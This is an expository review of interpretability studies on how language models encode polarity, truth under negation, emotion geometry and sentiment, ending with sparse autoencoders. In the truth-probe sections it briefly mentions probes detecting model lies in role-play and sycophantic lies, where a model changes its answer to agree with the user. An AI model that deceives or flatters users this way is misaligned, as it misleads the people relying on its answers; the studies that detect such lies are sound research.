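In *Disentangling Linguistic Features with Dimension-Wise Analysis of Vector Embeddings*, Karwa and Singh (2025) looked for individual embedding coordinates that encode a linguistic property. For each of nine properties, they had a language model write 1,000 pairs of sentences, with each pair differing only in that property. Their "polarity" pairs swap a word for its antonym, as in "She passed the exam" and "She failed the exam". A separate set of "negation" pairs adds *not*.

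For each sentence, they averaged the final-layer hidden states over its tokens. They then scored every coordinate. Sixty percent of the score depended on whether the coordinate shifted consistently between the two sentences of a pair. The rest depended on how much information the coordinate alone gave about which sentence it came from, and on its weight in a logistic regression restricted to the most useful coordinates.

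A probe using all 768 BERT coordinates could tell the first sentence of a polarity pair from the second with 97.75% accuracy. The eight highest-scoring coordinates were enough to reach about 92.9%, which is 95% of the full probe's accuracy, while the 100 lowest-scoring ones gave only 55.75%. On control pairs of unrelated sentences, all 768 coordinates gave 52%, which is close to chance, as expected.

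This shows that a few coordinates carry most of the contrast, but the contrast may be simpler than opposition. The probe can identify the second sentence only because the pairs have a consistent order, typically with the negative sentence second. It therefore probably detects negative wording such as *failed*, much as a sentiment classifier does. A useful test would be a neutral sentence such as "She took the exam", which should fall between the other two if the model has one two-sided axis, but could fall near either end if the probe has found a one-sided dimension.

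The number eight doesn't count subdimensions either. A single direction can spread over eight coordinates, and each coordinate can contribute to many directions.

Karwa and Singh also tested whether the coordinates selected for one property could predict another. Among the sets selected for other properties, the top 25 coordinates for negation predicted polarity in BERT best, with 89.5% accuracy. They take this as a sign that the two properties are related in meaning, but the ten highest-scoring coordinates for each have only one in common. Coordinates can also predict a property well without any such relation. Among the sets not selected for tense, the one from the unrelated control pairs predicted tense best, with 91.5% accuracy.

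The results for polarity also vary between models:

| Model | Accuracy with all coordinates | Coordinates needed for 95% of it | Best borrowed set |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 97.75% | 8 | Negation, 89.5% |
| GPT-2 | 99.75% | 28 | Quantity, 83.0% |
| MPNet | 98.5% | 6 | Negation, 95.75% |

GPT-2 spreads the contrast over more coordinates. Its best set of coordinates borrowed from another contrast is the one for quantity (*two cookies* and *several cookies*), which has no obvious link to antonyms. Karwa and Singh did not intervene on any of the models, so it is unknown whether removing the eight BERT coordinates would change BERT's behavior.

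### How truth combines with negation

Earlier researchers had found that probes trained to recognise true affirmed statements failed on negated ones. Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, explain why. They gave LLaMA3-8B simple statements on six topics, such as the locations of cities and the symbols of elements, and recorded the hidden state at the final full stop in layer 12. They modelled each hidden state as

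a = μ + τt_G + τp t_P

Here τ is +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and p is +1 for an affirmed statement and −1 for a negated one. The average μ is calculated separately for each topic and polarity. The general truth direction, t_G, points from false to true for both affirmed and negated statements. The polarity-sensitive direction, t_P, points from false to true for affirmed statements and the opposite way for negated ones.

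In a small example with μ subtracted, t_G is (1, 0) and t_P is (0, 1). A probe trained only on affirmed statements will point roughly from the average false statement to the average true one, along t_G + t_P = (1, 1). The last column repeats the calculation with t_P doubled to (0, 2), so this probe points along (1, 2).

| Statement | τ | p | Position | Score on t_G | Score on affirmed probe | Same, with t_P doubled |
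|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | +1 | +1 | (1, 1) | 1 | 2 | 5 |
| Paris is in Australia | −1 | +1 | (−1, −1) | −1 | −2 | −5 |
| Paris is not in Australia | +1 | −1 | (1, −1) | 1 | 0 | −3 |
| Paris is not in France | −1 | −1 | (−1, 1) | −1 | 0 | 3 |

The affirmed probe separates the first two statements perfectly. When t_G and t_P have the same length, it gives both negated statements a score of 0, so it can't tell them apart. When t_P is longer, it ranks the false negated statement above the true one. In general, if the two directions are perpendicular, its score for a negated statement is

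τ(‖t_G‖² − ‖t_P‖²)

The probe therefore works on negated statements only if t_G is longer than t_P. The relative lengths of t_G and t_P could easily vary between models, which may explain why results differ. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) proposes that the failure depends more on the model than on the type of probe.

Bürger and colleagues also used principal component analysis to count the directions. They averaged the true and the false statements on each topic, which removes most variation unrelated to truth. With affirmed statements alone, one component explained about 60% of the remaining variance. After they added negated statements, the first two components together explained over 60%. These two components had cosines of 0.87 with t_G and 0.93 with t_P. Adding statements joined by *and* or *or* didn't produce a significant third component.

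Two components would have explained only 17% of the variation if the differences between true and false statements had been equal in length and perpendicular to one another across the twelve sets of affirmed and negated statements. The two shared directions therefore do simplify the description. However, a probe could still separate true from false statements about cities after the researchers removed both directions, so some truth-related information is evidently specific to a topic.

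A classifier built mainly on the general direction, t_G, distinguished lies from truthful replies in role-play scenarios with 95% accuracy, compared with 79% for ordinary logistic regression.

### What the polarity-sensitive direction tracks

t_P tracks the product τp, which indicates whether a statement would be true with any *not* removed. The product is +1 for both "Paris is in France" and "Paris is not in France", and −1 for both statements about Australia.

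The formula above predicts the changes between layers that Poulis and colleagues found when they trained probes at every layer of Llama-3.1-8B. From layer 4, a probe trained on affirmed statements about cities was almost perfect on other affirmed statements. On negated ones, its AUC was close to 0 from layer 4 to layer 10, which means it almost always ranked false statements above true ones. At layer 7, t_P explained about 38% of the truth-related variance and t_G about 10%. At layer 12, each explained about 33%. By the middle layers, t_G dominated and the affirmed probe also worked on negated statements.

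Poulis and colleagues conclude that the early probes mainly capture whether a sentence contains a negation. That can't be right as it stands. Affirmed statements contain no negation, so a probe that only detected *not* couldn't separate the true ones from the false ones. A more likely explanation is that the early layers register that Paris goes with France, and later layers combine this with the *not*. If so, t_P is an intermediate step in judging a sentence rather than a second kind of truth.

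They also point out that Bürger and colleagues analysed only layer 12, where the two directions happen to be equally strong, so the two-dimensional picture describes one stage of the model's processing. Truth in arithmetic becomes readable only in later layers, and asking the model to judge correctness changes the directions again.

As with positive and negative emotion, the same plane can be described with different axes, such as a truth direction for affirmed statements, t_G + t_P, and another for negated ones, t_G − t_P. For truth, however, some evidence favours t_G and t_P. Bürger and colleagues found that true and false numerical comparisons, such as "Fifty-one is smaller than sixty-two", separate along t_G but not t_P. This also fits the idea that t_P reflects stored associations, since a model is unlikely to have memorised a link between those two numbers.

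### Whether two directions are enough

Later studies support the view that models represent truth along two directions for simple factual statements with and without *not*, and along more than two across different kinds of truth. There is much weaker support for the claim that the number of directions depends on how much factual information a model encodes.

Vicidomini reproduced the effect of negation in Qwen2.5-1.5B, the only one of the 14 models tested for it. A direction fitted to affirmed statements had an AUC of 0.981 on new affirmed statements but 0.079 on negated ones, where the general direction had an AUC of 0.954. The truth directions for affirmed and negated statements had a cosine of −0.415. If t_G and t_P are perpendicular, this cosine implies that t_P is about 1.6 times as long as t_G, which is why the affirmed direction tends to score false negated statements above true ones.

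The argument about knowledge compares two ways of reading truth. Vicidomini collected pairs of affirmed sentences, such as "The Sun is a star" and "The Sun is a planet", subtracted one hidden state from the other, and took the direction along which these differences were largest. The results for this single axis and for a trained linear probe in Qwen2.5-1.5B were:

| Material | Single axis (AUC) | Trained probe (AUC) | Gap |
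|---|---|---|---|
| 45 pairs of well-known facts | 0.938 | 0.989 | 0.051 |
| 250 pairs of more obscure facts | 0.792 | 0.854 | 0.062 |
| 250 pairs from two different datasets | 0.638 | 0.841 | 0.203 |

Vicidomini concludes that truth is nearly one-dimensional for facts the model knows and takes more dimensions for other facts. However, the first two gaps differ by only 0.011, half the study's reported sampling error for a single AUC with 250 pairs. The comparison between models doesn't clearly support the conclusion either. Within a model family, the gap is supposed to shrink as knowledge grows, but the larger Granite model completed more facts correctly than the smaller one (34% against 26%) and had a slightly larger gap. The instruction-tuned Gemma model knew slightly less than its base version, but its gap was 0.007, compared with 0.098 for the base version.

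A more basic problem is that a linear probe also reads a single direction. If it does better than the single axis, that shows the axis isn't the best direction, but not that truth needs several. For example, suppose the differences between the true and false sentences in four pairs are (5, 1), (−5, 1), (4, 1) and (−4, 1). The differences are largest along the first coordinate, but its sign varies, so it can't be used to tell true from false. The second coordinate is always higher for the true sentence, so a probe could rely on it alone.

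The large gap for mixed material does suggest that different kinds of facts have different truth directions, and Vicidomini tested this separately. The study fitted an axis for each of 33 kinds of fact, such as a person's mother tongue or a product's manufacturer, and measured the cosines among them. The pattern of cosines correlated positively between models in all 91 pairs, with an average correlation of 0.798 after correction for measurement error. If the differences between the axes had been pure noise, the patterns would not have correlated across models.

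Ying and colleagues tested probes on a wider range of truths in Llama-3.3-70B: definitions, empirical facts, logic, facts about fiction, and ethics. Probes trained on one domain generally worked on the others, but they did little better than chance (AUC about 0.55) on sycophantic lies, in which the model changes its answer to agree with the user. A probe trained on all the domains together worked on all of them, so there is a general direction even where probes don't transfer between individual domains.

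To look for further directions, they trained a probe on all the domains, removed its direction from the hidden states, and trained another. Repeating this gave five perpendicular directions, all of which separated true from false statements well. This is weaker evidence for five dimensions than it appears, because one difference in meaning can produce more than one probe. Suppose true and false statements differ only along (1, 1), but the second coordinate has four times as much noise variance as the first. The best probe then relies more on the first coordinate and points along (4, 1). Removing that direction leaves the perpendicular direction (1, −4), along which true and false statements still differ, so a second probe can also separate them.

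Their other experiment avoids this problem. They removed all the information a linear probe could use to recognise truth in one domain, then trained new probes. Performance in that domain fell to chance, but probes for the other domains still worked perfectly on their own material. If truth had exactly the same direction in every domain, those probes would have failed too. The new probes also transferred to some domains and not others, which suggests that some directions are shared by only a few kinds of truth. Some of the domain-specific information could still come from how the statements are worded, since a language model generated most of them.

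Ordinary cosines between probes would have exaggerated the separation. They were close to zero for most pairs of domains, even though a probe trained on definitions had an AUC of 0.99 on empirical facts. Ying and colleagues therefore weighted the cosine by Σ, the covariance matrix of the test data:

cos_Σ(w_A, w_B) = w_AᵀΣw_B / √(w_AᵀΣw_A × w_BᵀΣw_B)

The weighted cosine is the correlation between two probes' scores on the test data. For example, probes with weights of (1, 3) and (1, −3) have an ordinary cosine of −0.8. If the first coordinate has a variance of 100 and the second a variance of 1, their weighted cosine is 0.83, because their weights differ only on the coordinate that hardly varies. The weighted cosine explained 98% of the variation in how well probes transferred, compared with 56% for the ordinary cosine. Some of this strong relationship is expected, since a probe whose scores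 match those of a successful probe should also succeed.

A model's training also affects how closely the kinds of truth align. Probes trained on definitions, facts, logic and fiction had an AUC of 0.74 on sycophantic lies in the base version of the 70-billion-parameter Llama model, but 0.62 in the chat version.

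## Emotion as a test case

Psychologists have mapped emotion using people's ratings, so researchers can compare language models with an independent map. They had no such map for truth, where one direction was not enough once sentences contained *not*. Two of the emotion maps, a circle and a V, have different implications for polarity, and researchers have reported finding each one in language models. These findings conflict less than they seem to, mainly because the study that found a circle did not include neutral text in its map.

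### The circle and the V

Both maps place valence on the horizontal axis and arousal on the vertical one. In the circular model, which the psychologist James Russell proposed in 1980, the two axes are perpendicular and the neutral state is at the centre. Excitement is at the upper right, calm at the lower right, anger at the upper left and gloom at the lower left.

*Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models* (Choi and Weber, 2026) describes a V-shaped alternative that has become more popular in recent years. Neutral is at the vertex, and one arm rises for pleasant feelings and the other for unpleasant ones, because stronger feelings of either kind tend to be more activating.

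Neither the circle nor the V is a straight axis from negative to positive. In the circle, excitement and calm can be equally pleasant, so valence alone can't tell them apart. A thin V is closer to a straight axis because it is a line folded at neutral. If arousal always equals the absolute value of valence, then valence determines arousal, and an emotion with a valence of −3 has an arousal of 3. The embedding still needs two directions to represent the fold, just as it needs two to match both signed and unsigned emotion ratings.

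The V shape is also consistent with two separate dimensions, one for positivity and one for negativity, each starting at zero. If no word is both positive and negative, every word lies on one of these two axes, which together form a V rotated by 45 degrees. Words for mixed feelings, such as *bittersweet*, would fall between the arms.

The circle doesn't fit this scheme. Its lower half contains emotions that are calmer than neutral, but the sum of positive and negative feeling can't fall below zero. Arousal in the circle must therefore be a separate two-sided axis from calm to activated, rather than just strength of feeling. For example, a person can be deeply sad and have very little energy. The two maps differ in whether neutral lies in the middle of the emotions or at their lower edge.

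### A circle from steering vectors

Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Valence-Arousal Subspace in LLMs*, found a circular layout of emotions in Llama 3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B. They used GoEmotions, a collection of Reddit comments that people labelled as neutral or with any of 27 emotions. For each emotion, they averaged the hidden states at its comments' last tokens and subtracted the average for neutral comments. This gives a steering vector that points from neutral to the emotion.

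They then asked each model to rate the names of the 27 emotions for valence and arousal, from −1 to 1. Llama gave *anger* a valence of −0.67 and an arousal of 0.87, and gave *sadness* −0.80 and −0.60. To find a direction that matches the ratings, the researchers computed the principal components of the steering vectors and used ridge regression, which chooses weights β that minimise

‖Zβ − y‖² + λ‖β‖²

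Here Z holds the emotions' positions on the components, y holds the ratings, and λ sets the penalty on large weights. They did this once for valence and once for arousal, then made the two directions perpendicular by removing any overlap between them. The right angle between them therefore can't count as evidence for the circular model.

In Llama, the emotions' positions correlated with the ratings at 0.97 for valence and 0.87 for arousal. These correlations are weaker evidence than they appear, because the regression was fitted to the same 27 emotions. Without the penalty, a regression on 26 components could reproduce any 27 ratings perfectly. Repeating the procedure with shuffled ratings would show how high the correlations can be by chance.

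The first principal component is better evidence because it was computed without the ratings. It correlated with valence at 0.89 in one layer. No component correlated with arousal above 0.54.

Sun and colleagues also projected 44,728 English words onto the axes and compared the results with human ratings. The best correlation was 0.71 for valence but only 0.23 for arousal, which explains about 5% of the variance. Sun and colleagues suggest that arousal depends on context that isolated words lack. That may be part of the reason, but the people who rated the words for arousal also saw them without context. The regression may also have found an arousal axis that fits the 27 emotions but generalizes poorly to other words.

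#### How circular the circle is

To measure circularity, Sun and colleagues fitted a circle to the 27 points and divided the average distance from its centre by the standard deviation of those distances. They report ratios of 4.08 for Llama, 3.13 for Qwen3-8B and 2.76 for Qwen3-14B. Points spread evenly over a disc would have a ratio of about 2.8, so only Llama's layout is clearly more ring-like than a disc.

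The score can also be high when the emotions don't form a full ring. If half the emotions were at (1, 0) and the other half at (−1, 0), every point would be the same distance from the centre, so the score would be infinite, even though the emotions would form two clusters at the ends of a single axis.

Llama's own ratings come fairly close to this. None of the 27 emotions has a valence between −0.30 and 0.50, and only *sadness* and *disappointment* have an arousal below zero. The pleasant and calm quarter of the map is empty, with *relief* on its border at zero arousal. Even so, a circle fitted to these ratings scores about 5.7, higher than any of the layouts in the embeddings. Since the axes were chosen to reproduce the ratings, some of the circularity probably comes from the ratings. Sun and colleagues point out that the method doesn't strictly guarantee a circle, because the ratings concern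 emotion names and the vectors come from comments, but the fits of 0.97 and 0.87 show that the two layouts are very similar.

#### Steering along the two axes

The steering results look more like a V. Sun and colleagues steered Llama along the axes while it responded to 130 emotionally neutral prompts, then scored the text with a separate model on scales from 1 to 5. At the highest strength, the results were:

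| Steering towards | Change in valence | Change in arousal |
|---|---|---|
| Pleasant | +0.75 | +0.49 |
| Unpleasant | −0.73 | +0.22 |
| Activated | Negligible | +0.50 |
| Calm | Negligible | −0.16 |

Steering towards pleasant text raised arousal almost as much as steering along the arousal axis. Steering towards unpleasant text also raised it, as expected if the relationship between pleasantness and arousal is V-shaped, with arousal lowest for neutral text. Steering towards calm had only a small effect, which also fits a V because neutral text would already be near the minimum. However, the unsteered text had an arousal score of 3.29, so it could have fallen much further.

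These scores may reflect the language more than the model's geometry because, as Sun and colleagues note, people tend to rate strongly pleasant or unpleasant text as more arousing. Strong steering also damages the text. In other tests at the same strength, 84% to 94% of outputs steered towards negative valence were unlike anything the model normally produces. Results at moderate strengths would be more reliable.

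### A V from pairwise classifiers

Choi and Weber gave Gemma-2-9B and Mistral-7B comments from GoEmotions, each with a list of emotions in random order, and asked the models to choose one emotion. They averaged the hidden states over the whole prompt at every layer. For each pair of emotions, they trained a logistic regression to tell the two apart and treated its accuracy on new comments as the distance between them. If the classifiers separate joy from anger more accurately than joy from love, joy counts as further from anger than from love.

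Classical multidimensional scaling turns a table of distances into a map. It squares the distances in the table D, subtracts the row and column averages, and finds the main directions of the resulting matrix:

B = −½ J D² J

where D² squares each entry separately and J subtracts the averages. On the resulting two-dimensional maps, neutral was near the vertex of a V, with pleasant emotions along one arm and unpleasant ones along the other.

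Choi and Weber rotated and rescaled each map to match human valence and arousal scores for 17 emotion words as closely as possible, then repeated this 2,000 times with shuffled labels. The match was significant in 36 of 42 layers in Gemma, 17 of 32 in Mistral (including the final 14), and 34 of 80 in Llama-3-70B-Instruct. At a 5% threshold, about two of Gemma's layers would pass by chance, so Gemma's maps contain some of the human structure. But a map could match well through valence alone, so the number of matching layers isn't evidence for a V shape over a circle.

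#### How accuracy can bend a line

Using accuracy as a distance can make a straight line look like a V, because accuracy can't exceed 100%. Suppose anger, neutral and joy lie at −1, 0 and 1 on one axis. Anger and joy are then twice as far from each other as either is from neutral. If classifiers separate neutral from each emotion with 90% accuracy, they can separate anger from joy with at most 100% accuracy, not the 180% that a straight line would require.

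The three distances become 0.9, 0.9 and 1.0. On a flat map, these form a triangle with neutral about 0.75 from the line between anger and joy. The emotions started on a straight line but now form a V with neutral at the vertex.

This ceiling did constrain the results for Gemma, whose classifiers averaged over 90% accuracy at every layer. Choi and Weber also tried cosine distance between the average hidden states, which doesn't have the same ceiling. They again found clear clusters, and significant agreement with human ratings across all layers. Accuracy therefore probably didn't create the whole layout, but the clusters and agreement could appear even if the emotions didn't form a V. A more direct test would measure how far neutral lies from the line between the pleasant and unpleasant emotions in the original hidden states.

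The same ceiling affects their finding that the variation is spread over many directions. They measured this with the participation ratio, (Σλ)²/Σλ², where each λ is the variation along one direction. The ratio equals 10 if ten directions share the variation equally. Gemma's ratio was about 17, but the maximum for 20 emotions is 19, reached when all the emotions are equally far apart. If nearly every pair has an accuracy between 90% and 100%, the distances are nearly equal, so the ratio must be high. Mistral's classifiers were less accurate and its ratio was lower, between 9 and 14 out of a maximum of 15.

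#### Which comments and emotions remain

Choi and Weber built the maps only from comments that the model had classified correctly, which were 19.4% of the total for Gemma and 13.7% for Mistral. Both rates are well above the 3.6% expected from random guessing among 28 labels, but most of the comments still went unused.

This selection probably makes the emotions look more distinct, because clear examples are more likely to remain than comments that express mixed feelings. Mixed comments should fill the space between the arms of the V. The model's answer also always matches the label for the remaining comments, so a classifier may partly detect the answer the model is about to give.

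The selection also removed emotions that could distinguish a V from a circle. Choi and Weber kept only emotions with at least 100 correct classifications, which left 20 of the 28 labels for Gemma and 16 for Mistral. *Relief* had 55 for Gemma and 40 for Mistral, so neither map includes it. It is the calmest pleasant emotion in Llama's ratings, and calm, pleasant emotions would fill the lower right quarter of a circle.

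#### Whether the V is a folded line

Choi and Weber also tested whether the V is a bent line. They used Isomap, a method that measures distance from neighbour to neighbour and so follows a curve instead of cutting across it. When they reduced the emotions to one dimension, Isomap preserved neighbourhoods better than ordinary scaling did, with median improvements of 0.161 for Gemma and 0.127 for Mistral on a measure with a maximum of 1. With two or more dimensions, the methods performed about equally well.

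This supports a folded axis from unpleasant through neutral to pleasant. But a straight axis would give the same result if the accuracy measure made it look bent, so the result doesn't show whether the fold exists in the hidden states.

Choi and Weber then tried to use the fold in steering. They steered Llama-3-70B-Instruct from joy to anger, either directly or by adding one direction from joy to neutral and another from neutral to anger. If the model's hidden states follow a V, the route through neutral should keep them closer to states the model normally produces, and the text should be more coherent. But three people rated the coherence of the angry sentences about the same for both routes, at 2.47 out of 10 for the direct route and 2.40 for the route through neutral. The experiment is a poor test of the V, however, because adding two vectors at the same layer is the same as adding their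 sum, so the hidden state may never have passed through neutral.

### Emotion vectors in Claude and open models

In 2026, Nicholas Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic studied a much longer list of emotions in Claude Sonnet 4.5. In *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model*, Hollowell (2026) describes their method and repeats it in the base version of Gemma 2 27B, which has not been trained as an assistant.

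Claude wrote 205,200 short stories, each about one of 171 emotions, without naming the emotion. It wrote 12 stories for each combination of an emotion and one of 100 topics, so differences in topic should largely cancel. The researchers averaged the hidden states in each story from the 50th token onwards, when the emotion should be clear, then averaged the results over each emotion's stories. They subtracted the average for all 171 emotions from each emotion's average. They also removed the directions that accounted for half of the variation in emotionally neutral dialogues, because these probably track things like formatting or word frequency.

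In Claude, the first principal component of the emotion vectors accounted for about 27% of the variance and correlated with human valence ratings at 0.81. The second accounted for about 14% and correlated with arousal at 0.66. These components were not fitted to the ratings, so their correlations are more convincing than the 0.97 and 0.87 from the ridge regression.

Hollowell found similar correlations with human ratings in Gemma, 0.72 for valence and 0.67 for arousal, but doesn't count arousal as replicated. Arousal matched the ratings only in later layers and only with the full set of 171 emotions, whereas valence was stable. The ratings cover 45 of the emotions, so the correlations have a fairly large margin of error.

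Two later studies tested more models:

| Model | Correlation with valence | Correlation with arousal |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.81 | 0.66 |
| Gemma 2, three sizes, base and tuned | 0.71 to 0.78 | 0.36 to 0.67 |
| Apertus-8B, best layer | 0.76 | 0.45 |
| Gemma-4-E4B, best layer | 0.83 | 0.41 |

The Gemma 2 figures come from *The Geometry of Emotion Representations Across Scale, Depth, and Instruction Tuning* (Hollowell, 2026). *Where Do Models Find Happiness?* (van der Ben, Baur and colleagues, 2026) tested the last two models, using stories that each had written. The arousal correlation never exceeded 0.21 in either model with stories by Apertus, but it exceeded 0.40 in both with stories by Gemma. The correlation therefore depends heavily on the text used, and a weak result may mean that the stories didn't vary enough in arousal.

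Valence isn't always the leading component either. In Apertus, the first component hardly correlated with valence in the first half of the network. In Gemma-4-E4B with Apertus's stories, the correlation peaked in an early layer and was near zero a few layers later. The distances between emotions changed little over those layers, so the model probably still represented valence, but along a different component.

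*Do Emotion Concepts Generalize Across Sources, Modalities, and Architectures in Vision-Language Models?* also favours valence.

In a 2026 study, 14 of 21 sets of emotion vectors correlated with human valence ratings at more than 0.8, while only four correlated that strongly with arousal ratings. But each set contains only six emotions, so a correlation of 0.8 falls just short of significance at the 5% level.

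The plane of valence and arousal also leaves out most of the differences among the emotions, since the first two components account for about 41% of the variance in Claude. For example, Llama's ratings put anger and fear at almost the same point, (−0.67, 0.87) and (−0.70, 0.80), yet people easily tell them apart. When Hollowell sorted the 171 emotions into ten families, seven or eight of an emotion's ten nearest neighbours typically belonged to its own family. The boundaries moved when the sorting started from a different random point, so the families are better evidence of finer structure than of ten distinct subdimensions.

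### Where neutral belongs

Differences in method explain much of the disagreement between the circle and the V. Choi and Weber included neutral comments as a point on the map. Sun and colleagues used neutral comments only as a baseline, then centred the map on the average emotion. Llama's arousal ratings for the 27 emotions average 0.51, so that centre is far from neutral.

Centring therefore changes what counts as low arousal. *Gratitude* moves to the lower half of the map, although Llama's arousal rating for it is 0.42, above neutral. Neutral itself moves from (0, 0) on the rating scales to about (−0.05, −0.51), near the bottom of the map, level with *relief* and above only *sadness* and *disappointment*. If the steering vectors follow the ratings, adding neutral to the circle would put it roughly where the vertex of a V should be.

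Sun and colleagues could check this without collecting new data. The steering vector for neutral is zero by definition, so they can find neutral's position on the centred map by averaging the 27 steering vectors, negating the result and projecting it onto the two axes.

The Anthropic method has the same gap, since it subtracts the average emotion and has no vector for neutral stories. Its list of emotions is better for finding a circle, and Hollowell reports that the emotions fall into the expected quarters of the circular model, but those quarters are still relative to the average emotion. Van der Ben and colleagues have 40 neutral stories. Plotting the average of those stories before removing the neutral directions would show whether calm emotions lie below neutral.

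The missing neutral point may also explain why these studies find a single valence axis running from negative to positive, while the decomposition guided by human ratings found separate positive and negative components. Most of the words in that decomposition were neutral.

### Splitting sentiment into several axes

Early research on sentiment in language models described it as a single axis. *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models* (Tigges, Hollinsworth et al., 2023) found a direction with positive text at one end and negative text at the other. Removing it eliminated 76% of a model's above-chance accuracy at classifying film reviews, so the model relied on it. Removing it only at commas, where the model seems to store a summary of the preceding text, caused nearly half of that loss. But classifying reviews as positive or negative needs only one direction, and the result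 doesn't show where neutral or mixed reviews would fall.

*Usage-Modulated Sentiment Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) looks for structure that a single direction misses by comparing positive and negative descriptions of the same event. The differences between their representations share a direction, but they also have structure that varies with usage. This suggests that sentiment has finer parts, but each difference runs from negative to positive, so the method can't test whether those parts are one-sided.

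*TOPol* (Gomez, Taibi and Kooistra, 2025) searches for axes without specifying sentiment in advance. It divides 9,986 Amazon reviews into 14 topics and records their hidden states in Gemma 3 4B. Within a topic, it splits the reviews into two groups, takes the difference between the group averages as an axis, removes that direction and splits the reviews again, up to four times per layer. It keeps an axis only if separate analyses of two halves of the reviews produce matching axes, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.6.

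This gave 543 axes. To identify the sentiment axis in each topic, Gomez and colleagues compared the axes with the difference between high-rated and low-rated reviews. The best matches had cosines between 0.71 and 0.97, so the method found sentiment in every topic. Another 106 axes were nearly perpendicular to sentiment, with cosines below 0.3.

A subdimension of sentiment would need to contrast good with bad in some specific respect, such as price or reliability. Most of the perpendicular axes that the researchers checked by hand do not do this. One separates reviews of computer equipment from reviews of audio equipment, and another separates religious and historical subjects from more general writing.

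One axis in the topic of how-to and reference books may qualify. Reviews at one end use phrases like *waste money* and reviews at the other use words like *excellent* and *comprehensive*, yet the axis has a cosine of only 0.03 with the rating direction. However, *workout* and *dvd* also appear at the negative end, so the axis may only separate exercise videos from reference books, and the videos may get worse reviews on average.

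The method also overstates the number of independent axes. Gomez and colleagues report 33 to 45 perpendicular axes per topic, but the procedure makes axes perpendicular only within a layer, and each layer can contribute at most four. Their plot for one topic shows a large block of axes that point in almost the same direction. The axes can't support a claim about polarity either, because splitting reviews into two groups always produces two ends.

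### How far training sets the order

A model's training can determine which quality varies most in its embeddings. *Examining Structure of Word Embeddings with PCA* applies the same analysis to Czech embeddings from models trained for different tasks, so the results can be compared directly.

In the sentiment-analysis model, the first component of the embeddings captured valence, but in a Czech-to-English translation model trained for this 2019 paper, it separated verbs from nouns. The sentiment embeddings contained almost no information about parts of speech, with no correlation above 0.07.

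Unlike the sentiment model, general language models learn to predict the next word, which requires much more than valence. In *TOPol*, the sentiment axis was the first split in only one of the 14 topics, even though half of the reviews were clearly positive and half clearly negative. The studies of emotion vectors find valence first because they compare emotions only with one another, so they can't show that valence comes first in the embedding space as a whole.

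Instruction tuning seems to have little effect on the order of the emotional dimensions. Hollowell compared base and instruction-tuned versions of Gemma 2 at three sizes, and valence ranked first in all six models. Tuning raised the valence correlation by about 0.05 to 0.06 and lowered the arousal correlation by 0.02 to 0.14. All of these changes were smaller than 0.15, the minimum the study had set in advance for a meaningful difference. However, the six models aren't fully independent, because Google trained the two smaller sizes partly to imitate a larger model.

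Some of the structure is present before the model processes any context. Hollowell built emotion vectors by averaging the token embeddings of the stories. The first component of these vectors correlated with valence at 0.48 to 0.51, but the second correlated with arousal at only 0.12 to 0.18. Words like *smile* and *funeral* may indicate valence on their own, while arousal depends more on how the words combine. This gives some support to Sun and colleagues' suggestion that arousal requires context.

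The choice of emotions also affects the order of the components. In Llama's ratings of the 27 GoEmotions labels, valence has about 3.5 times the variance of arousal. Even if a model represented both equally strongly, valence would come first in a principal component analysis of those emotions. A fairer test would add emotions like *serenity* and *boredom* so that the two vary equally, then check whether valence still comes first.

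## Whether sparse autoencoders reveal subdimensions

Most of the emotion studies began with a list of emotions, so they could find structure only among those emotions. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) learns a large dictionary of directions from a model's hidden states without such a list, and researchers work out afterwards what each entry, or latent, represents. When they train a larger dictionary on the same hidden states, several narrower latents often replace a broad one, and these look like subdimensions.

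Some of the narrow latents are probably parts of a broader quality. Others combine largely unrelated qualities, because training favours using few active latents for each input. The number of latents related to a quality also changes with the size of the dictionary, so it can't be read as the number of parts that quality has.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

An SAE has an encoder, which turns a hidden state x into a list of activations f, and a decoder, which uses the activations to rebuild x:

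f = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec

Each column of W_dec is the direction of one latent, usually scaled to length 1. The function σ sets negative values to zero, so by design no latent can have a negative activation. The rebuilt hidden state x̂ is a constant vector plus the sum of the active latents' directions, each multiplied by its latent's activation.

Training adjusts the weights to minimise

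‖x − x̂‖² + λS(f)

The first term is the reconstruction error. In the simplest version, S is the sum of the activations, and λ sets the weight of this penalty. Another common design, TopK, drops the penalty, keeps only the k largest activations and sets the rest to zero. In both designs, typically only a few dozen of the thousands of latents are active at once.

If a model stores its features in superposition, as Elhage and colleagues' small networks did, an SAE might recover them individually. Researchers name a latent by reading the passages that activate it most, though another language model now does this more often.

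### Feature splitting

*Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of feature splitting from earlier research. A small SAE had one latent for base64, a way of writing computer data as ordinary characters. A larger SAE had three, for letters, digits and encoded text within base64.

The three base64 latents look like good evidence for subdimensions, because the SAE was trained without labels for kinds of base64 and the latents are active on different text. If a latent for emotional text similarly split into latents for grief, anger and joy, that would suggest the model divides emotion that way.

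However, *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, points out that a split can also reduce the training loss without revealing anything new about the model. Or the broad latent may be the misleading one, because a dictionary with too few entries can merge features that tend to occur together, which the survey calls hedging. For example, a small dictionary might have one latent for both *soft* and *kind*. A larger dictionary that separates them corrects this mistake rather than dividing a real dimension into parts.

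### Telling new information from finer versions of the old

Leask and colleagues trained eight SAEs on hidden states from layer 8 of GPT-2 Small, with dictionaries of 768 to 98,304 latents. To compare two sizes, they used a method called stitching. An SAE's output is a sum of contributions from its latents, so they could add a latent from the larger dictionary to the smaller one and measure the change in reconstruction error. A drop in error meant that the latent carried information the smaller dictionary lacked, while a rise meant that the smaller dictionary already contained that information, so it was being added twice.

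Testing every combination would take too long, so the researchers sorted latents by cosine similarity. A latent in the larger dictionary counts as novel if its cosine similarity with every latent in the smaller one is below 0.7. Otherwise it is a "reconstruction latent", and they used it to replace the latents it resembled in the smaller dictionary. By adding the novel latents and making these replacements, they could turn one SAE into the next size up step by step.

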